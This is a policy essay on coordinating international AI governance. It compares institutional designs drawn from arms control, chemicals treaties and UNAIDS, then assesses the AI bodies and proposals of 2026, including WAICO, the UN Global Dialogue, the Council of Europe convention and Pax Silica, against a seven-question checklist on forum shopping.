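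The body would also need the power to correct a member's entry. Nuclear regulators have shared a seven-level accident scale since 1990, but each country rates its own accidents. Japan first rated the 2011 Fukushima accident level 4 and took a month to raise it to level 7, the same level as Chernobyl.

Governments can share a vocabulary without having identical rules. One participant in the Brookings dialogue wanted to keep the word "interoperability" for systems that exchange information, and argued that laws only need to be compatible, so that different rules can coexist. Participants also discussed the risk that harmonised rules drift towards the weakest version everyone will accept. They suggested tables showing which parts of one framework meet the requirements of another, which would spare companies duplicate work and leave governments free to require more.

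### Whose inspectors do the work

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, used an Uppsala University database to study 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Under bilateral treaties, the two governments inspected each other 95% of the time and used inspectors from an institution 4.9% of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time.

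A single inspectorate would need 50 separate arrangements to inspect 50 members, compared with 2,450 if each member inspected all the others. A government would also find it harder to dismiss a neutral inspectorate's findings as a rival's propaganda.

There is precedent in the data for a central inspectorate, but more than half of the multilateral cases had none. Several of the best-known bilateral treaties were between Washington and Moscow, which had satellites and large intelligence services, so part of the pattern may reflect that relationship. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as governments that inspected each other. An AI body might monitor large data centres remotely and send inspectors when something looked wrong.

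AI inspectors would have a harder job than chemical weapons inspectors because the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, whereas the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use. Inspectors would therefore have to judge how dangerous a capability is, and two institutions could reach different answers from the same evidence. Staff would also be scarce. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

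Joint inspections would let that staff do more. The International Atomic Energy Agency and Euratom, the EU's nuclear inspectorate, have shared equipment and divided up tasks since 1992 to avoid using two inspectors for one job, though each still draws its own conclusions. A safety body and a privacy regulator could similarly visit a developer together, take one copy of its training records and write separate findings.

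### The merged chemicals secretariat

Three treaties cover dangerous chemicals at different stages of their life cycle. The Basel Convention controls shipments of hazardous waste, the Rotterdam Convention lets countries refuse imports of certain chemicals, and the Stockholm Convention bans or restricts pollutants that persist in the environment. The pesticide DDT falls under all three. Each treaty had its own managers, lawyers and accountants until the treaties' members merged most of the administration.

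Switzerland proposed a joint head for the three treaties' secretariats in 2006, but governments did not accept the idea, according to IISD's *Building an effective future proof international chemicals and waste regime*. Instead, they created a working group with 15 representatives from each treaty. In February 2010 the members of all three treaties met simultaneously in Bali and approved a joint head. The post was filled in April 2011 and the merger began in early 2012, a decade after the UN's environment programme first encouraged closer cooperation.

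The treaties stayed legally separate, and their members adopted separate decisions. But the same staff now handled law, finance, computing and fundraising for all three, the budgets ran on the same cycle, and the conferences took place together or back to back. A former staff member recalled in Global Issues' *How Clustering Multilateral Environmental Agreements Can Bring Multiple Benefits to the Environment* (2025) that having several executives had hindered cooperation.

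*Review of the arrangements adopted pursuant to the "Synergies Decisions"* (Risby and Amador, 2013), the first evaluation, found that the secretariats had merged successfully. The new secretariat estimated that it would save $2.28 million to $2.55 million in 2012 and 2013, but the evaluators had no baseline to check this against. They found little evidence that countries had harmonised their laws and no observable improvement in how countries carried out the treaties. The reorganisation had also delayed the joint work programme.

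That evaluation came early, and few governments contributed to it. According to the BRS Conventions' *2013 Review of arrangements*, 25 governments answered the secretariat's questionnaire, although the Basel and Stockholm conventions each had well over 150 members. The members scheduled another review for 2017, for which assessors interviewed 100 people, received about 150 survey responses and made 40 recommendations, according to the BRS Conventions' *2017 Review of arrangements*.

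Boljkovac, Schally and Dodds (2026) report in *Lessons Learned from the BRS Conventions Synergies Process* that the 2017 review found clear benefits but described them as mostly incremental and managerial. Their report of this lukewarm verdict is credible because they support the model and want to extend it to biodiversity treaties. They think joint meetings especially helped small delegations, which had struggled to prepare for three sets of talks. But many developing countries still lacked the laboratories, expertise and money to carry out the Stockholm Convention, and a better-run secretariat could not make up for that.

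An AI body could expect similar gains from merging secretariats, but the merger would be harder to arrange. The UN's environment programme ran the Basel and Stockholm secretariats and part of Rotterdam's, all in Geneva. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization ran the rest of Rotterdam's from Rome, and that office stayed outside the merger. Most AI venues are like the Rome office because the OECD, UNESCO and the standards bodies each have their own management, members and budget.

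### UNAIDS and the cost of depending on donors

UNAIDS began work in 1996 to coordinate the UN's response to AIDS, according to Devex's *UNAIDS board launches new process for transition amid sunset calls* (2025). The UNAIDS secretariat leads on strategy, data and advocacy, and eleven cosponsoring organisations contribute expertise in their fields. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime, for example, leads on HIV in prisons. A unified budget covers the secretariat and part of the cosponsors' work.

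Deaths from AIDS fell from about 2.1 million in 2004 to about 630,000 in 2024. UNAIDS can take only part of the credit, because drugs became much cheaper and other programmes, including the Global Fund and the American PEPFAR, paid for much of the treatment. Its contribution to coordination is easier to see, because governments and donors use its targets and definitions to compare how many people know they have HIV, receive treatment and have the virus under control.

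The unified budget proved less durable. When donations fell short in 2016, UNAIDS cut the core funding it passed to its cosponsoring agencies by roughly half, and several reduced their AIDS staff. The shared budget had given the agencies a reason to work together, but it also meant that one shortfall weakened them all.

A deeper funding crisis followed in 2025. The secretariat began cutting its staff by more than half and its presence from 84 countries to 54, according to DevelopmentAid's *UNAIDS’ future in doubt as UN and agency diverge on closure plans*. The number of lead cosponsors fell from eleven to six. UNAIDS's *Terms Of Reference PCB Working Group on the further transition and integration* (2026) lists the World Health Organization and UNICEF among the six, and the other five cosponsors as affiliates. The change may make responsibility clearer, because the agencies no longer all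 hold the same title.

In September 2025 the Secretary-General proposed closing UNAIDS by the end of 2026 as part of a wider UN reform. The United Nations' *UN80 Initiative Progress and Next Steps* (2026) still listed closure as the objective in April 2026 and said other UN agencies would absorb the staff's expertise. The plan needed decisions from the UNAIDS board and the UN's Economic and Social Council, and some cosponsors would have to make their own decisions about participating.

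The UNAIDS board rejected closure at a special meeting on 26 October 2026 and chose a smaller "hub" (Cullinan, 2026, *UNAIDS Board Rejects ‘Sunsetting’, Opting Instead For Transformation*). The secretariat had already shrunk from 608 staff to 294, and its 2026 budget was $85.1 million. It will concentrate on leadership, coordination, data and support for communities, while the cosponsors take over more of the technical work.

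The board's decision is weak evidence that UNAIDS coordinates well, because many of those who fought to save it benefit from its work. It does show which functions its supporters were least willing to give up. An AI body that relied on voluntary donations would be similarly vulnerable in a crisis, since donors can count clinics or inspections more easily than conflicts it prevented. Regular contributions from members would make its coordinating work more secure.

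### The UN working group on AI

The UN has also tried coordinating its work on AI without giving anyone authority over the agencies. In October 2020 a committee of the Chief Executives Board (CEB) created a temporary working group under UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology. According to CEB's *HLCP Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence (2020-2025)*, the group was to exchange information, strengthen skills within the UN, contribute to existing efforts and cooperate on help for member states. Its tasks did not include deciding which agency's rule should prevail.

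The group wrote ten principles for the UN's own use of AI, which the Chief Executives Board endorsed in 2022. It then produced a paper on AI governance and an online hub listing more than 700 AI projects. The hub can help an agency find a partner or avoid repeating a project. But if two agencies gave governments contradictory advice, the group could only encourage them to talk.

The committee extended the group's mandate for a year in October 2024 and then ended it, but the group survived. According to ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI*, it has more than 50 UN entities as members and has become a "stable institutional coordination mechanism", with ITU and UNESCO as its secretariat. Its survival suggests that agencies find it useful, or at least easy to maintain. A fair test of its influence would be whether any agency has changed a rule or project because of it.

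### The case for leaving coordination to separate bodies

Many scholars expect separate institutions to work out their roles without a higher authority. In *A Theory of Emerging Order within Institutional Complexes* (2014), Thomas Gehring and Benjamin Faude argue that competition between overlapping institutions can produce a division of labour. A government that belongs to two institutions is bound by both sets of rules, so it usually wants them to be compatible. Each institution also needs its members' support, which gives it a reason to specialise in what it does better than its rival. Institutions can also help settle the boundary between their roles by deferring to each other.

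This mechanism depends on shared members, because a government that belongs to only one of two institutions suffers less when their rules contradict each other, and may even welcome the contradiction. AI is a difficult case because 118 countries had joined none of the seven initiatives in the UN's 2024 count. Roberts and colleagues also saw signs that China and Western countries were building separate systems. Institutions that share many members could still divide up their work, but there is less reason to expect that between those two systems.

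Elinor Ostrom's argument for experimenting in many centres does not depend on shared members. In a 2010 article on climate change, Ostrom also pointed out that local and national efforts can start to have an effect before the world agrees on a treaty. Suppose each safety test has a 40% chance of working, and the results are independent. If five regulators each try a different test, the chance that at least one works is 92%, compared with 40% for a single regulator trying one test.

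Regulators gain this advantage only if they publish comparable results and adopt the test that worked. Singapore's AI assurance sandbox, a promising example, matches companies with outside testers who look for specific problems, such as discrimination in hiring. Demand was strong enough that Singapore added an accreditation programme for the testers. Other countries can study both schemes before copying them.

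Ostrom strongly supported experimentation, but she also recognised weaknesses in systems with many centres. In climate policy, these included inconsistent rules, inadequate certification and "leakage", in which a polluting activity moves to a place with weaker controls. Inadequate certification resembles the choice of a lenient certifier in AI, and leakage resembles regulatory arbitrage, so she did not expect experimentation to solve forum shopping.

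The internet is a popular model for distributed AI governance. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) responds to a call led by Finland and Norway that raised the idea of a new institution. Komaitis points out that no organisation runs the whole internet. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes technical standards, regional registries coordinate numerical addresses, and ICANN coordinates domain names and other identifiers.

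Internet security developed in a similar way. After the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, disrupted much of the internet in 1988, a coordination centre opened in the United States, but it did not become a world authority. Other countries, companies and universities formed their own response teams, and in 1990 a forum called FIRST began linking them. Komaitis wants AI safety institutes to build a comparable network, with common test standards, accreditation, controlled access to models and ways to share sensitive information. A researcher in Nairobi might then find a language problem that testers in California had missed, and everyone could learn from it.

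Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet. The incentives also differ, because a network that ignores the internet's basic protocols cannot exchange data with other networks, while a developer that skips a safety test can still sell its model. Even on the internet, changes spread slowly when each network can wait for the others. Engineers published the main specification for IPv6, a larger address system, in 1998, but more than 25 years later roughly half of Google's users still connected without it.

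A network of safety institutes could work well for sharing methods and warnings, but it would have to rely on governments to make testing compulsory. Brookings' 2025 proposal for a distributed system has the same limit.

Roberts and colleagues make the fullest case for improving existing institutions. They doubt that governments would give a central body enough power to cover AI's many uses. Existing institutions could instead align their targets, share information, form partnerships and create ways to resolve conflicts, while new institutions would fill specific gaps. The OECD could provide expert guidance as a stopgap. Because many governments regard it as unrepresentative, the G20 would ideally delegate projects to it.

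Progress could continue in one forum while another was stuck. Roberts and colleagues cite climate policy after the failed Copenhagen summit of 2009 as a precedent, when more of the work shifted to national pledges, cities and companies. This broadened participation, but global carbon dioxide emissions were higher in 2025 than in 2009. Roberts and colleagues also accept that governments and companies may break promises in such a system, and that poorer civil society groups cannot attend every forum.

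### The decades before the WTO

Trade is one example of how long self-organisation can take. The WTO opened in 1995, 48 years after governments concluded the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. Over that period, average tariffs in the main trading countries fell from roughly 22% to single figures, so a looser system could make progress on a problem that governments already wanted to solve.

It did much less for countries whose interests conflicted with those of the largest markets. From 1974 to 1994, a separate agreement on textiles let rich countries limit imports from poorer ones in ways ordinary trade rules did not allow. Even the final move to a single system relied on pressure from the United States and Europe.

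A similar pace would be far too slow for AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months. Even with 24-month cycles, 48 years would cover 24 of them.

### The costs of a centre

Founding a central body can be slow too. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, according to figures cited by Cihon and colleagues. The round of talks that created the WTO involved 125 parties and took 91 months to achieve a 38% cut. Negotiations tend to take longer when a few countries have much more at stake than the others, or when companies know far more than governments, and both conditions apply to AI. While governments negotiate, the leading companies' habits may become the rules in practice.

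A central body also gives lobbyists one place to concentrate their efforts. Cihon and colleagues cite concerns about corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. An independent review later found no evidence of wrongdoing, but criticised how the organisation had handled possible conflicts of interest. Roberts and colleagues think an AI body would be easier to capture than the nuclear agency was, because large technology companies have strong commercial reasons to influence it.

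Spreading authority across many bodies does not necessarily prevent capture. A large company can send people to every meeting, while a charity with two staff has to choose which to attend. A single body that published its lobbying contacts and paid for public-interest groups to attend could be easier to watch than ten bodies with little press coverage.

Rigidity is a problem because founders have to guess which rules will still make sense later. Cihon and colleagues cite the International Labour Organization's difficulty in reforming its procedures in the 1990s. A central AI body that stopped being useful might survive and obstruct a better replacement. If it failed publicly, governments might lose confidence in later proposals.

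Three design features can reduce these costs:

- **Sunset clauses** end a rule or institution on a set date unless members renew it. They suit technical details, such as the amount of computing power that triggers an inspection. But if the rule simply disappears when talks fail, a government that dislikes it only has to block renewal. A safer clause would keep the old threshold until members replace it, or bring in one that an expert panel recommends.
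- **Modular agreements** have a core that everyone accepts and optional parts for particular subjects. The core could contain definitions, incident reporting and dispute rules, with separate modules for cyberattacks or biological risks. Members can add a module without reopening the rest. Since governments can decline a module, anything that prevents forum shopping belongs in the core.
- **Scheduled renegotiation** gives governments a date for changing the rules without having to create a crisis first. The Montreal Protocol goes further. Its members can tighten controls on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails, provided that majorities of both developed and developing countries agree. The change then binds every member without a new round of ratification, although adding a new chemical still requires an amendment.

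An AI treaty could use the Montreal method to update thresholds and tests, but require full consent for new powers. States with leading AI companies might refuse to let a majority bind them. If they did, the body would have to accept slower updates or offer those states a larger share of the vote.

### When each design coordinates better

The choice between one central body and several regulators depends partly on how far a mistake can spread. Suppose a central body has a 10% chance of leaving a serious gap in its safety test, and five separate regulators each have the same chance, independently of one another.

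| | One body | Five regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a gap somewhere | 10% | 41% |
| Chance of the same failure everywhere | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |

One body would be safer than five separate regulators if a developer could use a gap in any country to release a cyberattack tool worldwide. If a gap harmed only job applicants in the country with the gap, the average harm would be the same under both designs, but five regulators would almost never all fail together, and they could learn from whichever did best. In practice, regulators also copy each other's mistakes, so the advantage of having several would be smaller than in the table.

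A central body also coordinates better when two rules conflict and someone has to decide which one applies. Five regulators can exchange drafts for years without settling whether a developer should delete its training records or keep them for inspectors. A decision is needed more when the institutions have few members in common, because fewer governments are subject to both rules and so have a reason to resolve the conflict.

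Separate bodies work better than a central one when nobody yet knows which rule works, when conditions differ between countries, or when everyone gains from following the same standard and doesn't need to be forced. For example, a test for bias in medical software may need different data in Kenya and Norway, and a common file format for reporting the results may spread without a treaty.

A single AI treaty can use both designs. The central body could set minimum rules for incident reports and inspectors' access, and leave test methods to national institutes. It could also agree in advance when a subject should move from the institutes to the central body. For example, if two institutes tested the same model and still disagreed about its safety after six months, the body would order a joint test and decide which method members should use until the next review.

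## Testing the bodies and proposals of 2026

In 2026 governments signed a treaty for a new AI organisation, opened a UN dialogue and issued several appeals for something stronger. Anyone judging whether one of these could serve as a central body can ask the same seven questions about each:

1. **Scope.** Which AI issues does it cover, and do they include the ones whose rules conflict?
2. **Members.** Who has joined, and do they include the United States and China?
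3. **Conflicts.** Can it decide which rule prevails when its own rule clashes with another institution's?
4. **Other venues.** Does it stop members from taking the same matter elsewhere?
5. **Outsiders.** Does staying out cost a government or company anything?
6. **Staff.** Does anyone have the job of keeping its rules consistent with those of other bodies?
7. **Review.** Do members have to look at the arrangement again on a set date?

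The table gives the answers as of early December 2026.

| Body or proposal | Scope | US and China | Settles conflicts | Bars other venues | Cost for outsiders | Staff | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Civilian AI | China only | No | No | Little | Secretariat planned | Yearly council session |
| UN Dialogue and Panel | Civilian AI | Both | No | No | None | UN staff | Next session in May 2027 |
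| Council of Europe convention | Human rights, democracy, rule of law | US signature only | Only with EU law | No | None | Council of Europe staff | Reports by parties |
| Finnish-Norwegian call | Most advanced models | Neither | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | None | None |
| Pax Silica | AI supply chains | US only | No | No | Possible | US diplomats | Summits |
| White House accord | Companies' safety controls | US only | No | No | None | US officials | Deadlines up to January 2027 |
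| Paris Call | Testing and incident alerts | Neither | No | No | None | None | None |
| Guterres's request | AI risks | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | One-year target |
| Manchester Compact | Human control of AI | Both are in the G20 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | British officials | Undecided |

None of the bodies and proposals of 2026 stops members from going to other forums. Only one includes a power to settle conflicts, and that power is narrow. They have different weaknesses, and some of them would be much easier to strengthen than others.

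### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Ten African and 12 Asian countries signed, as did Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Eight more governments, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By 10 November, WAICO had 38 founding members (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026).

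Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law who examined the agreement's main articles, reports that WAICO comes into being only after three ratifications. China's legislature supplied the first on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The low threshold should allow an early start, but Magliveras worries that with only three members, two could hold a valid meeting, making WAICO in effect a bilateral arrangement.

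The WAICO agreement covers only civilian AI. WAICO's functions include aligning members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, which is close to a definition of policy coordination. It is also meant to match countries that need AI services with those that can supply them, help members build skills, cooperate with other international organisations and promote convergence with the UN's work.

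Members cannot determine from cooperation and convergence alone which of two conflicting rules to follow. Magliveras describes no clause that settles this, so members would fall back on the default rules of treaty law. China also does not want WAICO to be an exclusive forum. Sun and Zhou (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, report for Xinhua, China's state news agency, that joining will not affect a country's cooperation with third parties or place unnecessary constraints on its AI development.

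That assurance probably helped attract members, since many of them also want American chips and investment. Elgeldina reports in *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization* that Kazakhstan's AI ministry expected no negative legal consequences from joining. But an organisation that does not restrict its members' other options cannot deter them from using those options.

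WAICO's council could still adopt decisions that some members dislike. It aims for consensus, but if that fails, it can adopt a decision with the votes of two thirds of the members present and voting, as long as at least two thirds of all members attend. If all 38 signatories ratified, 26 members would make a quorum, and 18 votes, less than half the membership, could be enough to adopt a decision. A member that lost a vote could leave by giving a year's notice.

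WAICO's members will pay contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which has a special class for the least developed countries. WAICO may also accept money from companies and individuals. The council must approve these gifts, and they may not distort the organisation's purposes, but the agreement leaves the details to later financial rules. A designer worried about capture would want those rules to require WAICO to publish every gift.

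WAICO is most likely to affect forum shopping through technical standards. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications association of former Soviet states, lists harmonising them first among WAICO's main functions. WTO rules favour regulations based on international standards. If a lenient WAICO standard qualified as an international standard, an exporter's government could use it to challenge another country's stricter safety test, much as the United States used Codex standards to challenge the European ban on hormone-treated beef.

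It is unclear whether such a standard would qualify. In a 2012 ruling on tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body held that an international standardising body must be open to all WTO members. An agreement on protecting dolphins failed the test because new members needed an invitation. Any state may apply to join WAICO, but its council must approve each application, and a WTO panel would have to decide whether that approval is a formality.

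A conflict clause covering members' rules and standards would improve WAICO's result more than any other power. It would let up to 38 countries settle contradictions among themselves, and they could adopt it without waiting for the United States or the European Union. It would not bind the United States or give WAICO authority over American developers at home.

### The UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel

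The UN General Assembly created two bodies for non-military AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess risks, opportunities and impacts, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is where governments discuss policy. The panel is to present its annual reports to the Dialogue (Pan, 2025, *联合国大会通过决议设立全球人工智能治理新机制*).

These are the only bodies in the table that already include both the United States and China, because all 193 UN members can take part. However, membership does not imply support. The Assembly appointed the panel's experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

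The first Dialogue met in Geneva for two days in July 2026, after months of consultations. Its co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) quotes their argument that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone". It also identifies child protection as a standout theme, and notes that the inclusiveness that gives the UN its legitimacy makes it harder to agree on substance.

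A co-chairs' summary records what two diplomats heard, and no government has to act on it. At the second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, the next co-chairs are expected to take on the harder task of working towards common understandings on the priority areas for AI governance.

Child protection would be a good test of whether this amounts to coordination. It involves privacy law, schools, online platforms and criminal law, and several UN agencies already have an interest in it. If governments agreed on a definition of AI-generated abuse material and the agencies then used it, regulators could compare cases and companies would know what to report, neither of which would follow from a general statement that children deserve protection.

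The Dialogue could identify conflicts between rules, but no one has to respond to what it finds. The General Assembly could ask UN agencies whose advice conflicts to publish a joint answer by a fixed date. It could not simply put the Dialogue in charge of the UN's specialised agencies, because ITU and UNESCO answer to their own members. Asking for joint answers would help the Dialogue more than a larger budget or another round of consultations, and it would not need a new treaty. It would coordinate only UN agencies, so it would not affect forum shopping among national regulators.

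### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is a legally binding treaty, unlike the declarations and calls in the table. It covers AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security, and national defence is outside its scope.

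The United States, Canada and Japan helped negotiate the convention, and the United States signed it in September 2024, under the Biden administration. China took no part, and could join only after the treaty takes effect and all existing parties agree to invite it.

The convention takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. In August 2026, nearly two years after it opened for signature, Magliveras reported that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed and none had ratified. The European Commission had proposed in June 2025 that the EU conclude it (*Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025). Ratification by the EU would count toward the five signatories but not toward the three Council of Europe members.

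Where the convention addresses conflicts with other agreements, it mostly gives way to them. Parties with another agreement on the same matters may keep applying it if this is consistent with the convention's object and purpose, and EU members may apply EU rules between themselves on the same condition. This sensibly avoids a clash with the AI Act but leaves clashes with trade agreements or WAICO's future rules to treaty law. The convention also sets no exclusive forum for disputes, which parties settle by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose.

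Its provisions on follow-up are better. The parties will hold regular conferences, and each must report on what it has done, first within two years of joining and then periodically. Each must also have an independent and effective way to oversee compliance at home.

The treaty's main weakness against forum shopping is how it treats companies. Its duties apply to public authorities and to private actors working for them. For other companies, each party can apply the same duties or choose "other appropriate measures". Negotiators allowed this after the United States and some other non-European governments resisted automatic coverage. If one party made hiring-software companies follow the treaty's rules in full while another relied on a voluntary code, both could be complying, and a company could base itself in the second country.

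A single set of duties for companies would therefore strengthen the convention more than a new court would. But it would also make ratification harder for some governments that have already signed, and the convention needs those ratifications to take effect.

### The call led by Finland and Norway

On 21 September 2026 the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The 20 countries included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Japan were not among them. Other leaders could still endorse the statement after that date, so later counts may be higher.

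The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for evaluators to assess risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene governments when models pass certain capability levels.

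This proposal is the closest in the table to a central body for a set of linked, high-risk issues. Its call for all regions to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation also addresses the complaint that safety rules widen the gap between rich and poor countries. The leaders proposed only to explore the idea, so most of the checklist is still blank and a designer could still influence the answers.

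One of those answers is urgent for signers Australia, Canada and Singapore because they belong to the CPTPP, which restricts their power to demand source code. If the new institution's evaluators needed code from every developer before release, they would have trouble complying with both the CPTPP and the new treaty. The three governments could address this in the current talks on upgrading the CPTPP, well before anyone drafts the treaty.

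The larger problem is that both leading AI states are absent. An institution can verify what a developer does only if the developer or its government lets inspectors in. The signers have some leverage because the EU is a large market and the Netherlands makes machines essential for advanced chips. The most useful addition to the proposal would be the power to make market access depend on its tests, as a scheme that certifies countries would do. American and Chinese developers would then have a reason to submit to testing even if their governments stayed out. But those governments might retaliate, and the signers have not said whether they would accept that risk.

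### Pax Silica and the White House accord

The United States rejects centralised control, but it has formed groups of its own. Pax Silica, a State Department initiative, is meant to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other inputs for AI. By mid-2026 it had 24 member countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. At its summit in June, 35 economies signed a *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which favours entrepreneurship, fair competition and "trusted collaboration".

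Bean supports Pax Silica but reports criticisms that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Countries that stay outside could find advanced chips harder to get, because members control much of the supply. But no published rule gives members priority or sets out how outsiders can qualify. If Washington tied chip exports to a published safety test, Pax Silica would become a serious tool against developers looking for lenient jurisdictions. WAICO, by contrast, has a mandate to align rules but little leverage.

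The White House Accord on Super Intelligence applies directly to companies, which signed its voluntary commitments with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI of every kind. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

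The accord covers several of the developers that an international body would most want to inspect, and its deadlines are earlier than any treaty's could be. But companies have a reason to pick lenient auditors if they can choose their own and the public learns only that an audit took place. The most useful addition would be to let an independent authority approve the auditors and publish what they tested. Foreign regulators could then decide whether to rely on the audits instead of repeating them.

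### Three appeals from late 2026

On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signers included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common risk limits, so each signer can decide when testing is appropriate. A shared threshold that triggered a test would remove that discretion.

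Two weeks later, António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The May session of the Global Dialogue falls about halfway through that period and would be an obvious place to negotiate. A Secretary-General cannot make governments accept a framework, so the request most needs a negotiating mandate from the General Assembly. A majority could grant one over American objections, as it did for the tax convention, but the resulting framework might then not cover the country with the most powerful models.

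Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 has the advantage of including the United States, China, India, the EU and the African Union while being much smaller than the UN. But it works by consensus, so either the United States or China could weaken the text.

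The G20 also has no permanent secretariat. When the British presidency ends, the officials who drafted the compact will hand over to another government with its own priorities. The power to assign the follow-up to a standing institution such as the OECD would make the compact more durable without creating another secretariat. However, China and many developing countries might object to the OECD.

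### One more venue

A new body reduces the number of venues open to forum shoppers only if it absorbs or binds at least two existing ones. If it replaces one, the number stays the same, and if it replaces none, the number goes up. The Global Partnership on AI's merger with the OECD in 2024 reduced the number without creating a new body. None of the initiatives of 2026 has absorbed another body.

Kazakhstan backed American, Chinese and European initiatives in less than three months, which shows how easily a country can belong to several. On 25 June 2026, its deputy prime minister and AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the country up to Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Partnership in Washington (Government of Kazakhstan, *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*, 2026). Three weeks later he signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony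 of the Agreement*, 2026). In September, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev endorsed the Finnish-Norwegian call.

This was probably not forum shopping. Kazakhstan had not suffered a setback in any of these venues, and none of them had a strict rule for it to escape. Its government gave different reasons for each choice. The government's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership* emphasises computing power, investment and critical minerals, while its case for WAICO was to exchange good practice and narrow the technological gap. A middle-sized country that needs American chips and Chinese partners has good reason to maintain good relations with both the United States and China.

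But a government could later use these memberships to forum shop. Suppose Kazakhstan is planning a data centre, its Pax Silica partners ask it to exclude Chinese equipment, and WAICO's council adopts a guideline against rejecting suppliers because of their nationality. Kazakhstan could cite the guideline when it wanted Chinese equipment and its Pax Silica promises when it did not. No clause in either arrangement would resolve the conflict, and neither group could easily accuse Kazakhstan of breaking a rule.

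Overlap between these bodies does little harm now, because a forum shopper gains little by choosing between bodies that only advise. For countries that had joined none of the older initiatives, a founding seat at WAICO may also matter more than avoiding overlap. The harm is more likely to come later, because the bodies will be harder to merge once each has a headquarters, a budget and staff. Even the three chemicals treaties, with most of their staff in one city, took about six years to merge their secretariats.

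### Do the Chinese and Western initiatives compete?

In *Contested Multilateralism* (2014), the political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane examined how dissatisfied states or other actors use one multilateral institution to challenge another. These actors may move to an existing institution ("regime shifting") or create a new one ("competitive regime creation"). Germany and its allies did the latter in 2009, when they created a separate agency for renewable energy because they thought the International Energy Agency paid too little attention to it.

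Morse and Keohane set three conditions for contested multilateralism. An institution with established rules and practices must already exist. A dissatisfied coalition must shift its efforts to a different institution. And the second institution's rules must conflict with those of the first, or change them significantly. If they do neither, the two institutions may be doing different jobs.

WAICO at least partly meets the first two conditions. The OECD and the G7 had AI principles and reporting schemes before WAICO existed, and China and many developing countries had little say in writing them. But WAICO's founding terms do not make it a competitor, though it could become one. It has no rules of its own that could conflict with those of the OECD and the G7, and Sun and Zhou list support for the UN and its Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, among WAICO's three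 priorities.

American officials have been more open about wanting an alternative. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state behind Pax Silica, said it would shape an alternative to UN initiatives such as the Global Digital Compact, according to Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026). Judged by intent, the clearest challenge of 2026 was therefore the United States' challenge to the UN. Pax Silica does not meet the third condition either, because a non-binding partnership on supply chains does not contradict the compact's text.

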